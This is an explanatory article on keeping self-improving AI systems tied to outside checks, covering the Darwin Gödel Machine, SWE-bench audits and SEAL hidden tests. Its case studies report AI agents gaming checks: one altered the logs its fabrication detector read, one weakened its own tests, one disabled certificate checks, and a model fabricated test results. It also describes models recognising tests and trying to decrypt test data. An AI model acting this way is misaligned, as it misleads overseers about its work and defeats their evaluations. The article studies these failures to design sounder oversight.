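# Keeping a self-improving AI system's goals tied to outside checks: human review, independent benchmarks and formal invariants

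## What a goal anchor is and how a system's standard can drift

A self-improving AI system uses its own outputs or experience to change itself, and keeps some of the changes. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also requires that the change outlast the task that prompted it, and that the system do some of the exploring itself instead of relying on people to supply data. Such a system needs a way to tell a better version of itself from a worse one. A goal anchor is a source of judgement outside the system's own outputs that decides, or checks, which changes count as improvements. Examples include a person reading the results, an exam with known answers and a program that checks proofs.

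"Goal anchor" is a descriptive label, and the research papers use other terms. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, ask for an acceptance signal outside the control of the agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps). Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, write about protected evaluation. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes a "trusted runtime", a fixed part of the system that determines what is correct. The evolving part cannot edit it.

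The need for an anchor is older than these terms. In Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that generated and tested its own rules of thumb for solving problems, the user was in effect the anchor. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the program's practical success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted its output and pruned unproductive rules by hand.

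AI systems now do a good deal of the work of building their successors, under human direction. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that coding agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, while people remained central to the research. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors in their RAND paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026).

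### The improvement loop

In each round of the loop, the system finds a weakness, drafts a change, scores the changed version, and keeps or discards it. The next round starts from whichever version remains. Pu and colleagues call the four stages diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation, and illustrate them with a coding agent that keeps submitting fixes it has not tested. The agent notices the habit, drafts a standing instruction to run the tests before submitting, and tries the instruction on a separate set of coding tasks. If the results meet the acceptance criteria, the instruction stays and shapes every later task. A reminder that applied to only one submission would not count as self-improvement.

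A candidate is a changed version of the system that is being evaluated, and the incumbent is the version it would replace. Promotion is the decision to replace the incumbent with the candidate. The development signal is the score that guides these decisions from round to round. It can come from an executable test, known answers, the outcome in an environment, or a judge, which is a model that scores outputs in place of a person or a test.

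Pu and colleagues describe two further variants of the same agent. In the second variant, the agent leaves its instructions alone and revises the rule that picks past examples for training, so that later versions learn from more corrected mistakes. In the third, it revises the procedure that produces such rules, replacing a simple adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several possible rules. Under their definition, only the third variant is recursive self-improvement, because the agent changes the mechanism that makes improvements and the changed mechanism goes on to make more of them. In all three variants, the anchor is the set of acceptance criteria, which come from outside the agent.

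Ren and colleagues distinguish changes a system makes to its model from changes it makes to its scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model (other researchers say "harness"). Scaffold changes are quicker to make and easier to undo than model changes, which last longer. A system can also change its training data and its evaluator.

| What changes | Example in the shop's e-mail assistant |
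|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets) | It trains on those of its own replies that customers rated highly |
| Code | It adds a routine that looks up the order before drafting a reply |
| Prompts (standing written instructions) | It adds the line "ask for the order number first" |
| Memory | It stores a note that parcels to one island take a week |
| Training data | It drops angry exchanges from the conversations it will learn from |
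| Evaluator | It rewrites the checklist by which it marks its own drafts |

Rewriting the checklist is the odd one out. The replies can stay exactly as they were while their marks go up.

### Four ways for the score to mislead

A rising development signal is compatible with several kinds of failure, and they call for different remedies.

A system overfits a fixed test when its changes suit the particular questions on that test and help less elsewhere. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites the Mendel Gödel Machine, a coding agent that evolves its own scaffold. Its accuracy on the 60 tasks used during evolution rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. On two collections of tasks not used during evolution, the gains were 10.0 and 13.3 points, so the agent did improve, but by far less than its gain on the original 60.

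Luck alone can produce part of such a gap. Chen and colleagues consider a loop that scores its starting version and then 99 candidates, none of them any better, and promotes each candidate that beats the incumbent's score. Because every score contains some random error, the i-th version scored has a one-in-i chance of being the highest so far. The loop will therefore promote 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 candidates on average, or about 4.2. If the errors follow a bell curve, the final score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the first, though true performance has not improved. The calculation assumes independent errors, but real loops reuse the same questions, which correlates the errors, so Chen and colleagues offer the figure as a reference point, not a bound.

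Gaming a fixed test is a different problem, in which the system satisfies the test without doing the task. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics loop, from a study by Wang, in which the test for reaching used a spherical boundary. The agent learned to stop exactly on that boundary. Over 123 rounds the target task never succeeded, even though each change had to pass replays, paired trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task before the system accepted it.

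In both of these cases the test stays fixed. Guo and colleagues study what happens when the agent can also change the test. The simplest way to pass may then be to use easier cases, lower the pass mark, or check only a small part of the job. An agent can end up doing this without intending to cheat, just by trying to raise its score on its own tests. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system built on Lean (a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs), gives an example. An agent that can weaken the statement of a theorem, or add an assumption to it, can get a valid proof of something easier than the original.

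In the remaining failure, the system loses a property that no test measures, so the loss doesn't show up in any score. Pu and colleagues recount an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own improvement procedure. The experimenters planted tasks that used self-signed certificates, in which a website certifies its own identity. The agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the check that a secure connection leads to the right site. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after more rounds on a clean benchmark. If a benchmark scores only whether the code works, restoring the check would not raise the score. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) lists other safeguards that poisoned tasks can disable in the same way, including the validation of login tokens.

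Ordinary edits do damage similar to that experiment's deliberate poisoning. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), an outside gate replayed test cases against an agent's proposed edits and rejected 383 of the edits. Of those, 211 improved on the failure that prompted them but degraded behaviour the gate was meant to protect. A rule based only on the original failure would have kept all 211. The gate inspected at most two protected cases in each round, so it may well have missed other damage.

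Fresh questions expose overfitting, but they do little to prevent gaming if the same flawed evaluator grades them. Locking the test away stops the system from editing it but doesn't protect properties the test never covered.

### Audits and their two kinds of independence

An audit checks a claimed improvement with a measurement that was not used to choose the changes. Chen and colleagues split this requirement into two.

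The tasks must be fresh, meaning that the loop has never used them to select changes and nobody has used them to tune the settings or pick which saved version to report. Each such use gives the loop or its developers another chance to select a result that is high by luck. A team can easily break this rule by accident. If it runs ten versions on its final benchmark and publishes the best one, it has made the benchmark part of the development signal.

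The grader must also not share the judge's systematic errors. Suppose the judge likes long answers, and the loop has duly learned to write them. An audit on new questions will still flatter the system if its grader likes long answers too. Chen and colleagues put this as an equation. Write b for the judge's bias in favour of a given version, and λ (lambda) for the degree to which the audit's grader shares that bias. Then, on average,

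audited gain − true gain = λ × (b of the final version − b of the starting version).

If the loop has raised the bias by 10 points and the grader shares half of it (λ = 0.5), the audit will overstate improvement by 5 points. This distortion disappears when λ is 0. If the same judge is used in the same way for both the loop and the audit, λ is 1 and the audit overstates improvement by the full 10 points, however new the questions are.

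Using a judge from another company may not solve this. In a self-play study by Zhou that Chen and colleagues discuss, a model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while accuracy against hidden correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, and so did a strict panel of three. The only way to estimate λ is to compare the grader with a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as an executable check, a fixed set of labelled answers, or a panel of experts with measured agreement. Open-ended work is the hardest to audit because it often has no executable check.

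### Criterion drift and slow drift

Criterion drift is a change in the standard used for evaluation, so scores from different rounds are no longer comparable. If the shop's assistant rewrites its checklist in June, a mark of 80 in May and a mark of 90 in July do not show that the replies got better. The standard can also drift without an edit to the checklist, because a model that reviews its own work can grow more lenient as it changes. Pu and colleagues cite work in which model-written code reviews became more favourable while the code got worse. One fix is to rescore the older versions under the new criteria, which makes the scores comparable again, but someone still has to establish that the new criteria are good. Chen and colleagues found 14 studies whose systems changed their own evaluators, and 8 of these had no fixed outside reference for the changes.

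Slow drift is a decline, or a change of aim, in steps too small to notice in any one round. It can happen even when the standard stays fixed. For example, a gate might promote any candidate that scores within 2% of the incumbent, a sensible allowance for noise. If each of twenty successive candidates is 2% worse than the last, all of them pass, and the system ends with about two thirds of its original performance (0.98 to the twentieth power is 0.67). The gate fails because it compares each candidate with the latest incumbent, whose performance has also fallen. Checking any one round more closely would not help much, because on a test of 100 questions, a system that gets about 70 right can easily gain or lose four or five by chance, while a 2% decline amounts to one or two.

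Comparing each candidate with the starting version as well as with the incumbent would catch this decline, provided the test covers the affected behaviour. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* provides some evidence that the problem is real, reporting that performance fell as approved rules accumulated, although each rule had passed its own check.

Drift can also erase the evidence needed to detect it. Pu and colleagues cite studies in which models lost rare patterns when they were trained on generated data instead of earlier data. A system that then looks for its weaknesses in the narrower data will miss failures that involve those patterns. After dropping its angry exchanges, the shop's assistant would have few left to show that it handles angry customers badly.

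### Three families of anchor

The three broad kinds of goal anchor are human review, independent benchmarks and formal invariants. They differ in who controls them, what they can detect and how often a self-improvement loop can use them.

Developers carry out human review themselves or consult reviewers and users. People can notice problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a reply that is accurate but faintly insulting. However, they have time to read only a small sample, so developers tend to ration review. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which presents a research agent that edits its own harness, describes a gate that holds back any self-modification with an unusually large gain until it has been reviewed. The gate is a reasonable guard against gaming, but it cannot catch slow drift, which never produces a large jump.

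An independent benchmark is controlled by whoever wrote its tasks and runs its scoring, and it measures only what those tasks exercise. A loop can run it in every round at modest cost, but each use for selection makes it less useful as an audit. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* recommends that developers keep the grading scripts, tests and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's reach. A test protected this way is a sealed test, meaning that the system can neither read nor edit its items and scores. A sealed test can still be flawed. The Infinity Machine kept its private test items and scorers away from its agents, but two of the verifiers that its human operator had written were still exploitable for a full iteration before the operator fixed them.

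A formal invariant is a precisely stated property that must hold after every change. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* gives the example that a modified harness may never give itself wider access to files or the network than its predecessor had. Whoever writes the specification and holds the checker has control, and *L3M* insists that this be someone other than the optimiser. The check can run on every change. Repeated use does not make a sound proof checker less reliable, as it does a sample of exam questions, because a valid proof does not depend on chance. However, the check covers only the stated property. Limits on file access are easy to state this way, but the qualities of a good reply to an annoyed customer are not, so the shop still depends on people and tests to judge those.

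## A public benchmark as the anchor: the Darwin Gödel Machine and SWE-bench Verified

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a program that repeatedly rewrites its own code and uses a public coding benchmark to check whether the changes helped. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) present it in *Darwin Gödel Machine* as a practical relative of the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for a system built on a large language model, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses test scores instead. The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks on which AI companies routinely reported new models' scores. Nine months after the paper appeared, OpenAI, which had curated the set, stopped using it because many of its tests were wrong and models had seen some of the answers.

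### How the agent rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves a coding agent, a folder of code that calls a language model the researchers never retrain. The code contains the agent's prompts, tools and workflow. The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another that could only view or overwrite whole files.

A parent agent produces each new agent by editing its own code. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads that code and the log of a task the parent failed, then proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. The parent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carries out the request. Because this editing is programming work, Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself.

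One early change let the agent view selected lines of a file and replace a single piece of text. Others made it attempt a task several times and use another model call to pick the best attempt. A human engineer might have added similar features.

A new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It does not have to beat its parent, so the system has no incumbent and no promotion in the usual sense. The benchmark score matters later, when the system picks the next parent. Each agent in the archive gets a weight,

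w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of test tasks it solved and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. Its chance of being the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The formula favours high scorers, but also agents that have had few offspring. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5, while one that solves 20% has a weight of about 0.047. Once the stronger agent has nine working offspring, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two have almost the same chance.

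This arrangement gives some protection against slow drift because the first agent and its score stay in the archive, and the search can branch from that agent again at any time. The benchmark also stays fixed, so early and late scores are comparable. The agents cannot edit the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

The archive can also keep agents that score lower than their parents. In the SWE-bench run, the best agent's lineage included two changes that lowered the score, at iterations 4 and 56. A gate that required improvement at every step would have rejected both.

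### Staged tests and what they showed

Testing is the expensive part. Zhang and colleagues estimate that running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, so they tested in stages. Each new agent first tried 10 tasks, mainly to check that it could still edit code. Agents that passed tried 50 more. Any agent that solved over 40% of the 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive then moved on to a set of 200 tasks, which included the first 60. The full run of 80 iterations took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

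Over that run, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The strongest open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced was designed by humans and solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. The Polyglot agents ran on o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

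Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and the best Polyglot agents on the whole benchmark, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. The improvement is real but about a third smaller than on the search tasks, which the whole benchmark includes. They report no such result for the 300 SWE-bench tasks that the search did not use. The 50.0% is therefore a development score, the archive's best result on tasks that helped shape the archive.

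To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always branches from the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every change, so the improver never improves | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

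Without the archive, the system made almost no progress on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. It also generated a smaller share of agents that could still edit code, 32.5% on SWE-bench against 51.3% in the full system. The gaps of about 11 points between the full system and the two middle rows are less certain. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the researchers report no repeat runs on SWE-bench.

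The transfer tests are better evidence that the agents learned something general. When the researchers swapped in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. The researchers also moved the agents between benchmarks, which comes closest to an audit because each agent was tested on tasks that had not been used in its search. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, up from 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%.

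Some of the transfer results were weak. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of o3-mini, the agent evolved on Polyglot scored 33.3% on that benchmark, against 32.0% for the first agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 36.8% against 35.6%. Gains of little more than one point hardly support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the improvements carry over to other models.

An agent could not see the benchmark's hidden tests while it worked on a task. But o1 could see them, along with the results, when it proposed the next change, so answers could in principle have leaked into an agent's code. The researchers asked o1 for general improvements only, and they found no sign of memorised tests when they inspected the logs and changes by hand. The transfer to Polyglot is also evidence against a leak, since answers to SWE-bench tasks would be useless there.

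### The agent that disabled its detector

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same system to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its working history grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as ordinary text, without running the command. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers built a detector that searched the agent's logs for these fabrications, and scored each agent from 0 to 2.

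After 150 iterations, one agent had reached 1.67 by legitimate means, including a routine that removed claims about tools the model had not used. Another got the full 2.0 after only two changes to its code. It had altered the records the detector relied on, despite an instruction not to, so the detector found nothing even though the fault remained.

The agents could not see the detector's code during self-modification. This helped somewhat, since the researchers saw this kind of cheating more often when the agents could read it. But the detector relied on logs produced by the agent's own code, and the agent could rewrite that code. A checker that the system cannot edit can still fail if the system controls its input, so the recording must also happen outside the part the system can edit.

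SWE-bench is harder to fool this way because the grader runs its own tests on the agent's code and doesn't rely on the agent's account of what it did. The dishonest agent had the highest score in the archive, but the archive keeps every change, so human reviewers at least have a chance of finding such an edit.

### How SWE-bench makes and grades a task

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests models on problems that programmers have already solved in 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each task starts from an issue, which is a report of a bug or missing feature. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the programmer's fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem.

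SWE-bench Verified uses two groups of hidden tests to grade a model's fix, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The first group fails on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second group, which checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else, should pass both before and after the fix. A model gets credit for a task only if every test in both groups passes.

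The benchmark looks like an excellent anchor because its results depend on running code, not on anyone's opinion. Its weakness is that programmers wrote the tests to check one particular repair, often after a long discussion with colleagues that the model never sees. A different repair may be just as good and still fail the tests.

OpenAI knew about this problem when it produced SWE-bench Verified in 2024. It asked experienced developers (93 of them, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*) to review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three people reviewing each. They removed tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests, leaving 500.

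Scores climbed quickly. In April 2025 the best open-source system with reproduced results solved 53.0% of the tasks. By February 2026 the leading score was 80.9%, up only from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

### The two audits of 2026

For the February audit, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. OpenAI found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in the tests or description that made them extremely hard or impossible even for the most capable person or model.

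The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests required details missing from the description. In one case the tests loaded a function by the exact name `get_annotation`, so a model that solved the problem but gave its function another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work beyond what was described. One task described a single bug in a mathematical routine, but the original fix had addressed three, and the tests checked all of them.

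The 138 tasks were ones that models often failed. Broken tests are most likely to turn up among such tasks, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. Still, the roughly 82 flawed tasks mean that at least about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed, well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated earlier. A model that failed those 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the leading score was within three points of that.

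OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its tasks can take a professional hours or days. GPT-5 did best in *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, solving 23.3% of the tasks.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation about five months later, in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of those tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of them. A closer review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by human engineers found 249.

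If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3%, then the model passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Some of these had tests so thin that an incomplete repair could pass. On others, the model must have met requirements that the task did not state.

### Contamination, and what private tasks cost

A model might meet an unstated requirement because the answer was in its training data. SWE-bench's projects and their repairs are on the open web, where companies collect that data. GPT-5.2 helped prompt the February audit by solving 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new option named `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that the project had added this option around version 4.1.

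OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, over up to 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original repair, or exact wording from the task, in at least some cases. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, a judge model checked the strongest cases for hints GPT-5 might have given. OpenAI published examples but did not estimate how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized.

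The Darwin Gödel Machine faced the same risk. Its 200 test tasks came from only three of the 12 projects (Django, Sphinx and Astropy) and included all four tasks that OpenAI later used to illustrate contamination. OpenAI tested newer models, so this doesn't prove that Claude 3.5 Sonnet knew those answers, but Zhang and colleagues thought SWE-bench was probably in models' training data.

Contamination casts much less doubt on the rise from 20% to 50% than on the 50% score as a measure of what the agent could do on code it had never seen. The model inside the agent stayed the same throughout the run, so any answers it had memorised were also available to the first agent. Better tools may have helped later agents use half-remembered repairs, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gain. This reasoning would not hold if a loop also retrained its model, because new training data could introduce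 answers between rounds.

One remedy is to keep the tasks private. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* divides its 1,865 tasks into a public set, a held-out set and a commercial set drawn from the private code of 18 start-up projects. Scale AI publishes results for the commercial set but not its tasks. Another approach is to use only tasks newer than the model's training data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists several benchmarks that do this, including LiveCodeBench and SWE-rebench. These tasks can end up in the training data of later models, so someone has to keep collecting new ones.

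Less obviously, keeping benchmark tasks private makes their quality harder to check. OpenAI could audit the public part of SWE-bench Pro because anyone could read the tasks, but outsiders cannot check the commercial set in the same way. A developer who anchors a self-improving system to private tasks therefore has to trust the owner's quality control.

### Wrong grading, and the limits of an audit

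A test that is too strict can make a useful change look worthless, so the self-improvement loop wastes effort or abandons a good line of work. If the test is too lenient, it rewards a change that did not work, and the loop then builds on that change.

OpenAI's February audit was poorly suited to finding lenient tests because it looked only at tasks that a model often failed, which excluded any task with tests so weak that every model passes. The July audit did look for weak tests. OpenAI's human reviewers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of the 731 tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews, and it suggests that a cheap automated audit may miss the errors that matter most to a self-improvement loop.

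Human audits are slow. The original selection of SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 individual reviews, three for each of 1,699 tasks, and still let through at least 82 flawed tasks. The February audit took more than 800 further reviews to find them. For SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews.

AI agents now make this work easier because they can run the tests and compare them with the description. But a developer who uses an agent to correct the benchmark used to check a similar agent is again involving the system in its own evaluation. People should make the final decision, as they did in OpenAI's review.

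### Models that recognise a test

A benchmark with sound, private tasks can still give misleading results if the model can tell it is being tested. The model may then behave better than it would in ordinary use, look for a shortcut that makes sense only in a test, or do worse on purpose.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, they asked the model up to five yes-or-no questions about the record's origin and scored the record by the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen record from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

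The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's rose from 0.78 to 0.83.

These figures measure what models can do when asked, not how often they wonder unprompted whether they are being tested, or whether they act on the answer. Other evidence suggests that some models do at least notice. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it withheld full results from three extreme scenarios, involving blackmail, attempted murder and a false accusation of financial crime, because Claude Haiku 4.5 so often remarked that it was being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum overview, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 went further on a web-research benchmark, trying to find the answers online and decrypt the test data.

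On a coding benchmark, the main danger is that a model that recognises the test can recall or look up the answer, since good behaviour alone won't pass a sound test. Epoch AI cuts off network access during its runs and deletes the project history after each issue, which includes the human-written fix. The problem is worse for qualities such as honesty or caution, where the score depends entirely on how the model behaves during the test. A self-improvement loop that selects for such a score could end up selecting for the ability to spot tests.

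The remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary work. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added such measures to a tool that runs automated behavioural tests on models. In coding, *RealSWE* (2026) rewrites tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro as requests a user would make. The underlying code is the same, so a model that has memorised the fix may still recognise the problem.

Realism also makes fair grading harder. Real requests are often vague, and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists the removal of ambiguous issues among the shortcomings of older benchmarks. Yet vague descriptions were one of the main reasons OpenAI judged so many SWE-bench Pro tasks to be broken. A model graded by fixed hidden tests has to guess what an unclear request means, whereas an engineer could ask.

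### Saturation, replacement and the broken time series

Even a flawless benchmark stops being useful for comparing systems once they solve nearly all of it. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues observed this while building self-improving agents in the same family as the Darwin Gödel Machine. When they kept the evaluation fixed, a long search stalled because the candidates had become so strong that their scores were about the same, and the search had no basis for choosing between them.

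Flawed tasks make that point come sooner. If the real limit of SWE-bench Verified is somewhere near 84%, a loop that has reached 80% has only a few points of genuine improvement left. Remembering answers or guessing hidden requirements then becomes the easiest way to raise its score further. Reusing the same tasks adds to the problem because it also favours candidates that got lucky.

The usual response is to switch to a harder or cleaner benchmark, and many are available. *Veritas* (2026) cites a second version of SWE-bench Pro from September 2026. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), engineers designed, built and checked tasks specifically for use as a benchmark, which is what OpenAI asked for when it gave up on tasks taken from old repairs. Such tasks are costly to write, but the engineers can match the tests to the description from the start.

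Replacing the benchmark breaks the time series, though, which is the most serious drawback for a self-improving system. The leading score on SWE-bench Verified was already about 75% in the summer of 2025, whereas the best score on SWE-bench Pro at its release was 23.3%, although no model had become worse. Because scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable, they would not reveal a decline that happened around the time of the switch.

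The choice of replacement benchmark can change which system looks better. Iacob and colleagues compare two recent coding benchmarks: DeepSWE, whose tasks were rewritten to prevent memorisation, and FrontierCode, which tests whether a human team would accept the code. GPT-5.5 does better on DeepSWE and Claude on FrontierCode. Whoever picks the new benchmark for a loop also decides, perhaps unintentionally, what counts as improvement.

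Scores from different dates can stop being comparable even when the tasks stay the same. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the tools, environments and limits it uses to run SWE-bench Verified, and scores improved significantly. It retested key models and now shows only the new results by default. Epoch AI also uses 484 of the 500 tasks, because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents the hardware behind its scores for a similar reason.

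To link scores from an old benchmark to scores from a new one, a developer has to run the same systems on both. This costs little for a single model but much more for an archive. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, about 41 of the 80 agents generated could still edit code. Testing each of them on 60 new tasks, at $350 per agent, would cost some $14,000, nearly two thirds of the price of the original run. Testing only the first agent and the current best would cost far less and would show whether the overall gain holds on the new benchmark. It would not be enough to continue the search, because the system would be choosing parents by comparing old scores with new ones.

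## A hidden test the agent cannot see: the SEAL experiments

An agent working on an open-ended task often has no public benchmark to run, so it writes its own tests. Guo and colleagues studied agents that rewrite both a program and the tests that grade it. Scores on the agents' own tests stayed high while many of the programs failed, and a small hidden test prevented much of the damage. The researchers call their method SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop), where "exogenous" means that the test comes from outside the agent.

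### A program and its tests, rewritten together

In these experiments, a language model writes a program that plays an Atari game. The model's weights never change. It edits two files, one containing the program (rules for moving the paddle, for example) and the other containing tests of that program. Each run starts with a weak program and some tests, and lasts ten rounds. In every round, the model reads both files, the test results and any earlier verdicts, then submits new versions of both files. The tests produce a self-score from 0 to 1, typically the share of tests that pass.

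Guo and colleagues measured real performance separately. At the end of a run, the surviving program played 30 complete games, six on each of five random seeds (numbers that fix the game's chance events) that the agent had never seen. They also altered the controls, for example by sometimes making the game repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The agent never saw these scores, and they did not affect which versions survived, so they serve as an audit.

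The researchers first ran the loop without protection, using seven models on each of five games (Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man). All 35 pairs of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, yet 15 of the final programs scored below random play. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had perfect self-scores in all five games, but its Pong program lost every point and its Seaquest program scored 0, compared with about 68 points for random button presses.

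The count of 15 should be read with caution because six are Pong programs that scored −21, the worst possible score but barely below the −20.7 of random play. Four of the other nine came from a single model, Qwen3.6-Plus. The Breakout results are easier to interpret. The models' self-scores were between 0.77 and 1.00, but their final programs averaged between 0 and 19.1 points, against a human reference of 30.5.

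Some agents never found a good strategy, while others found one and then edited it away. In one Breakout run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the program reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its self-test pass rate stayed near 1.00 throughout, so the tests couldn't distinguish better versions from worse ones.

The altered controls explain part of the gap between self-scores and real performance, but it is hard to say how much. Nobody told the agent about them, so even a careful test of the ordinary game could pass a program that fails when an action repeats. Scoring the same programs on the unaltered game would show how much of the gap comes from bad tests and how much from the unfamiliar controls. The altered controls don't explain the fall from 17.6 to 7.5, because they applied to both versions.

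### How SEAL decides

SEAL adds a second hidden test, which decides whether a new version survives. Guo and colleagues call this test an audit too, but it takes part in selection, so "gate test" is a clearer name. It runs the candidate and the incumbent on a fixed set of hidden games, separate from both the agent's own tests and the final evaluation, and averages the scores. It uses no judge model and no human reviewer. SEAL accepts the candidate if

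c ≥ b − δ, where δ = max(δ_min, ρ × |b|).

Here b is the incumbent's gate score, c is the candidate's, and δ is the slack, the largest drop that SEAL allows. The slack is a fixed fraction ρ of the absolute value of b, but never less than δ_min. The minimum leaves room for noise when the incumbent's score is close to zero. If ρ is 0.1, δ_min is 1 and the incumbent scores 14, the slack is 1.4, and any candidate that scores at least 12.6 passes.

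So a candidate does not have to beat the incumbent. This slack stops chance variation from blocking a good change, but it also permits small losses, which can add up over many rounds. After a rejection, the program and its tests revert to the incumbent's versions, and the agent learns only that SEAL rejected the change. It can still use its own tests for debugging.

The design has four conditions, each meant to close off a particular failure.

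| Design condition | Failure it closes |
|---|---|
| The system, not the agent, fixes the games and conditions of the gate test | The agent chooses easy cases |
| The agent cannot see the games, the conditions or the scores | The agent adapts its program to the test |
| The agent receives only "accept" or "reject" | The gate score becomes a new target |
| A candidate that clearly does worse does not replace the incumbent | The test detects a loss, but the loop deploys the worse version anyway |

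Over ten rounds, the agent gets at most ten yes-or-no answers about the gate test, which gives it little information to adapt to. This protection may not hold if a loop reuses the test hundreds of times.

### Six conditions on Breakout

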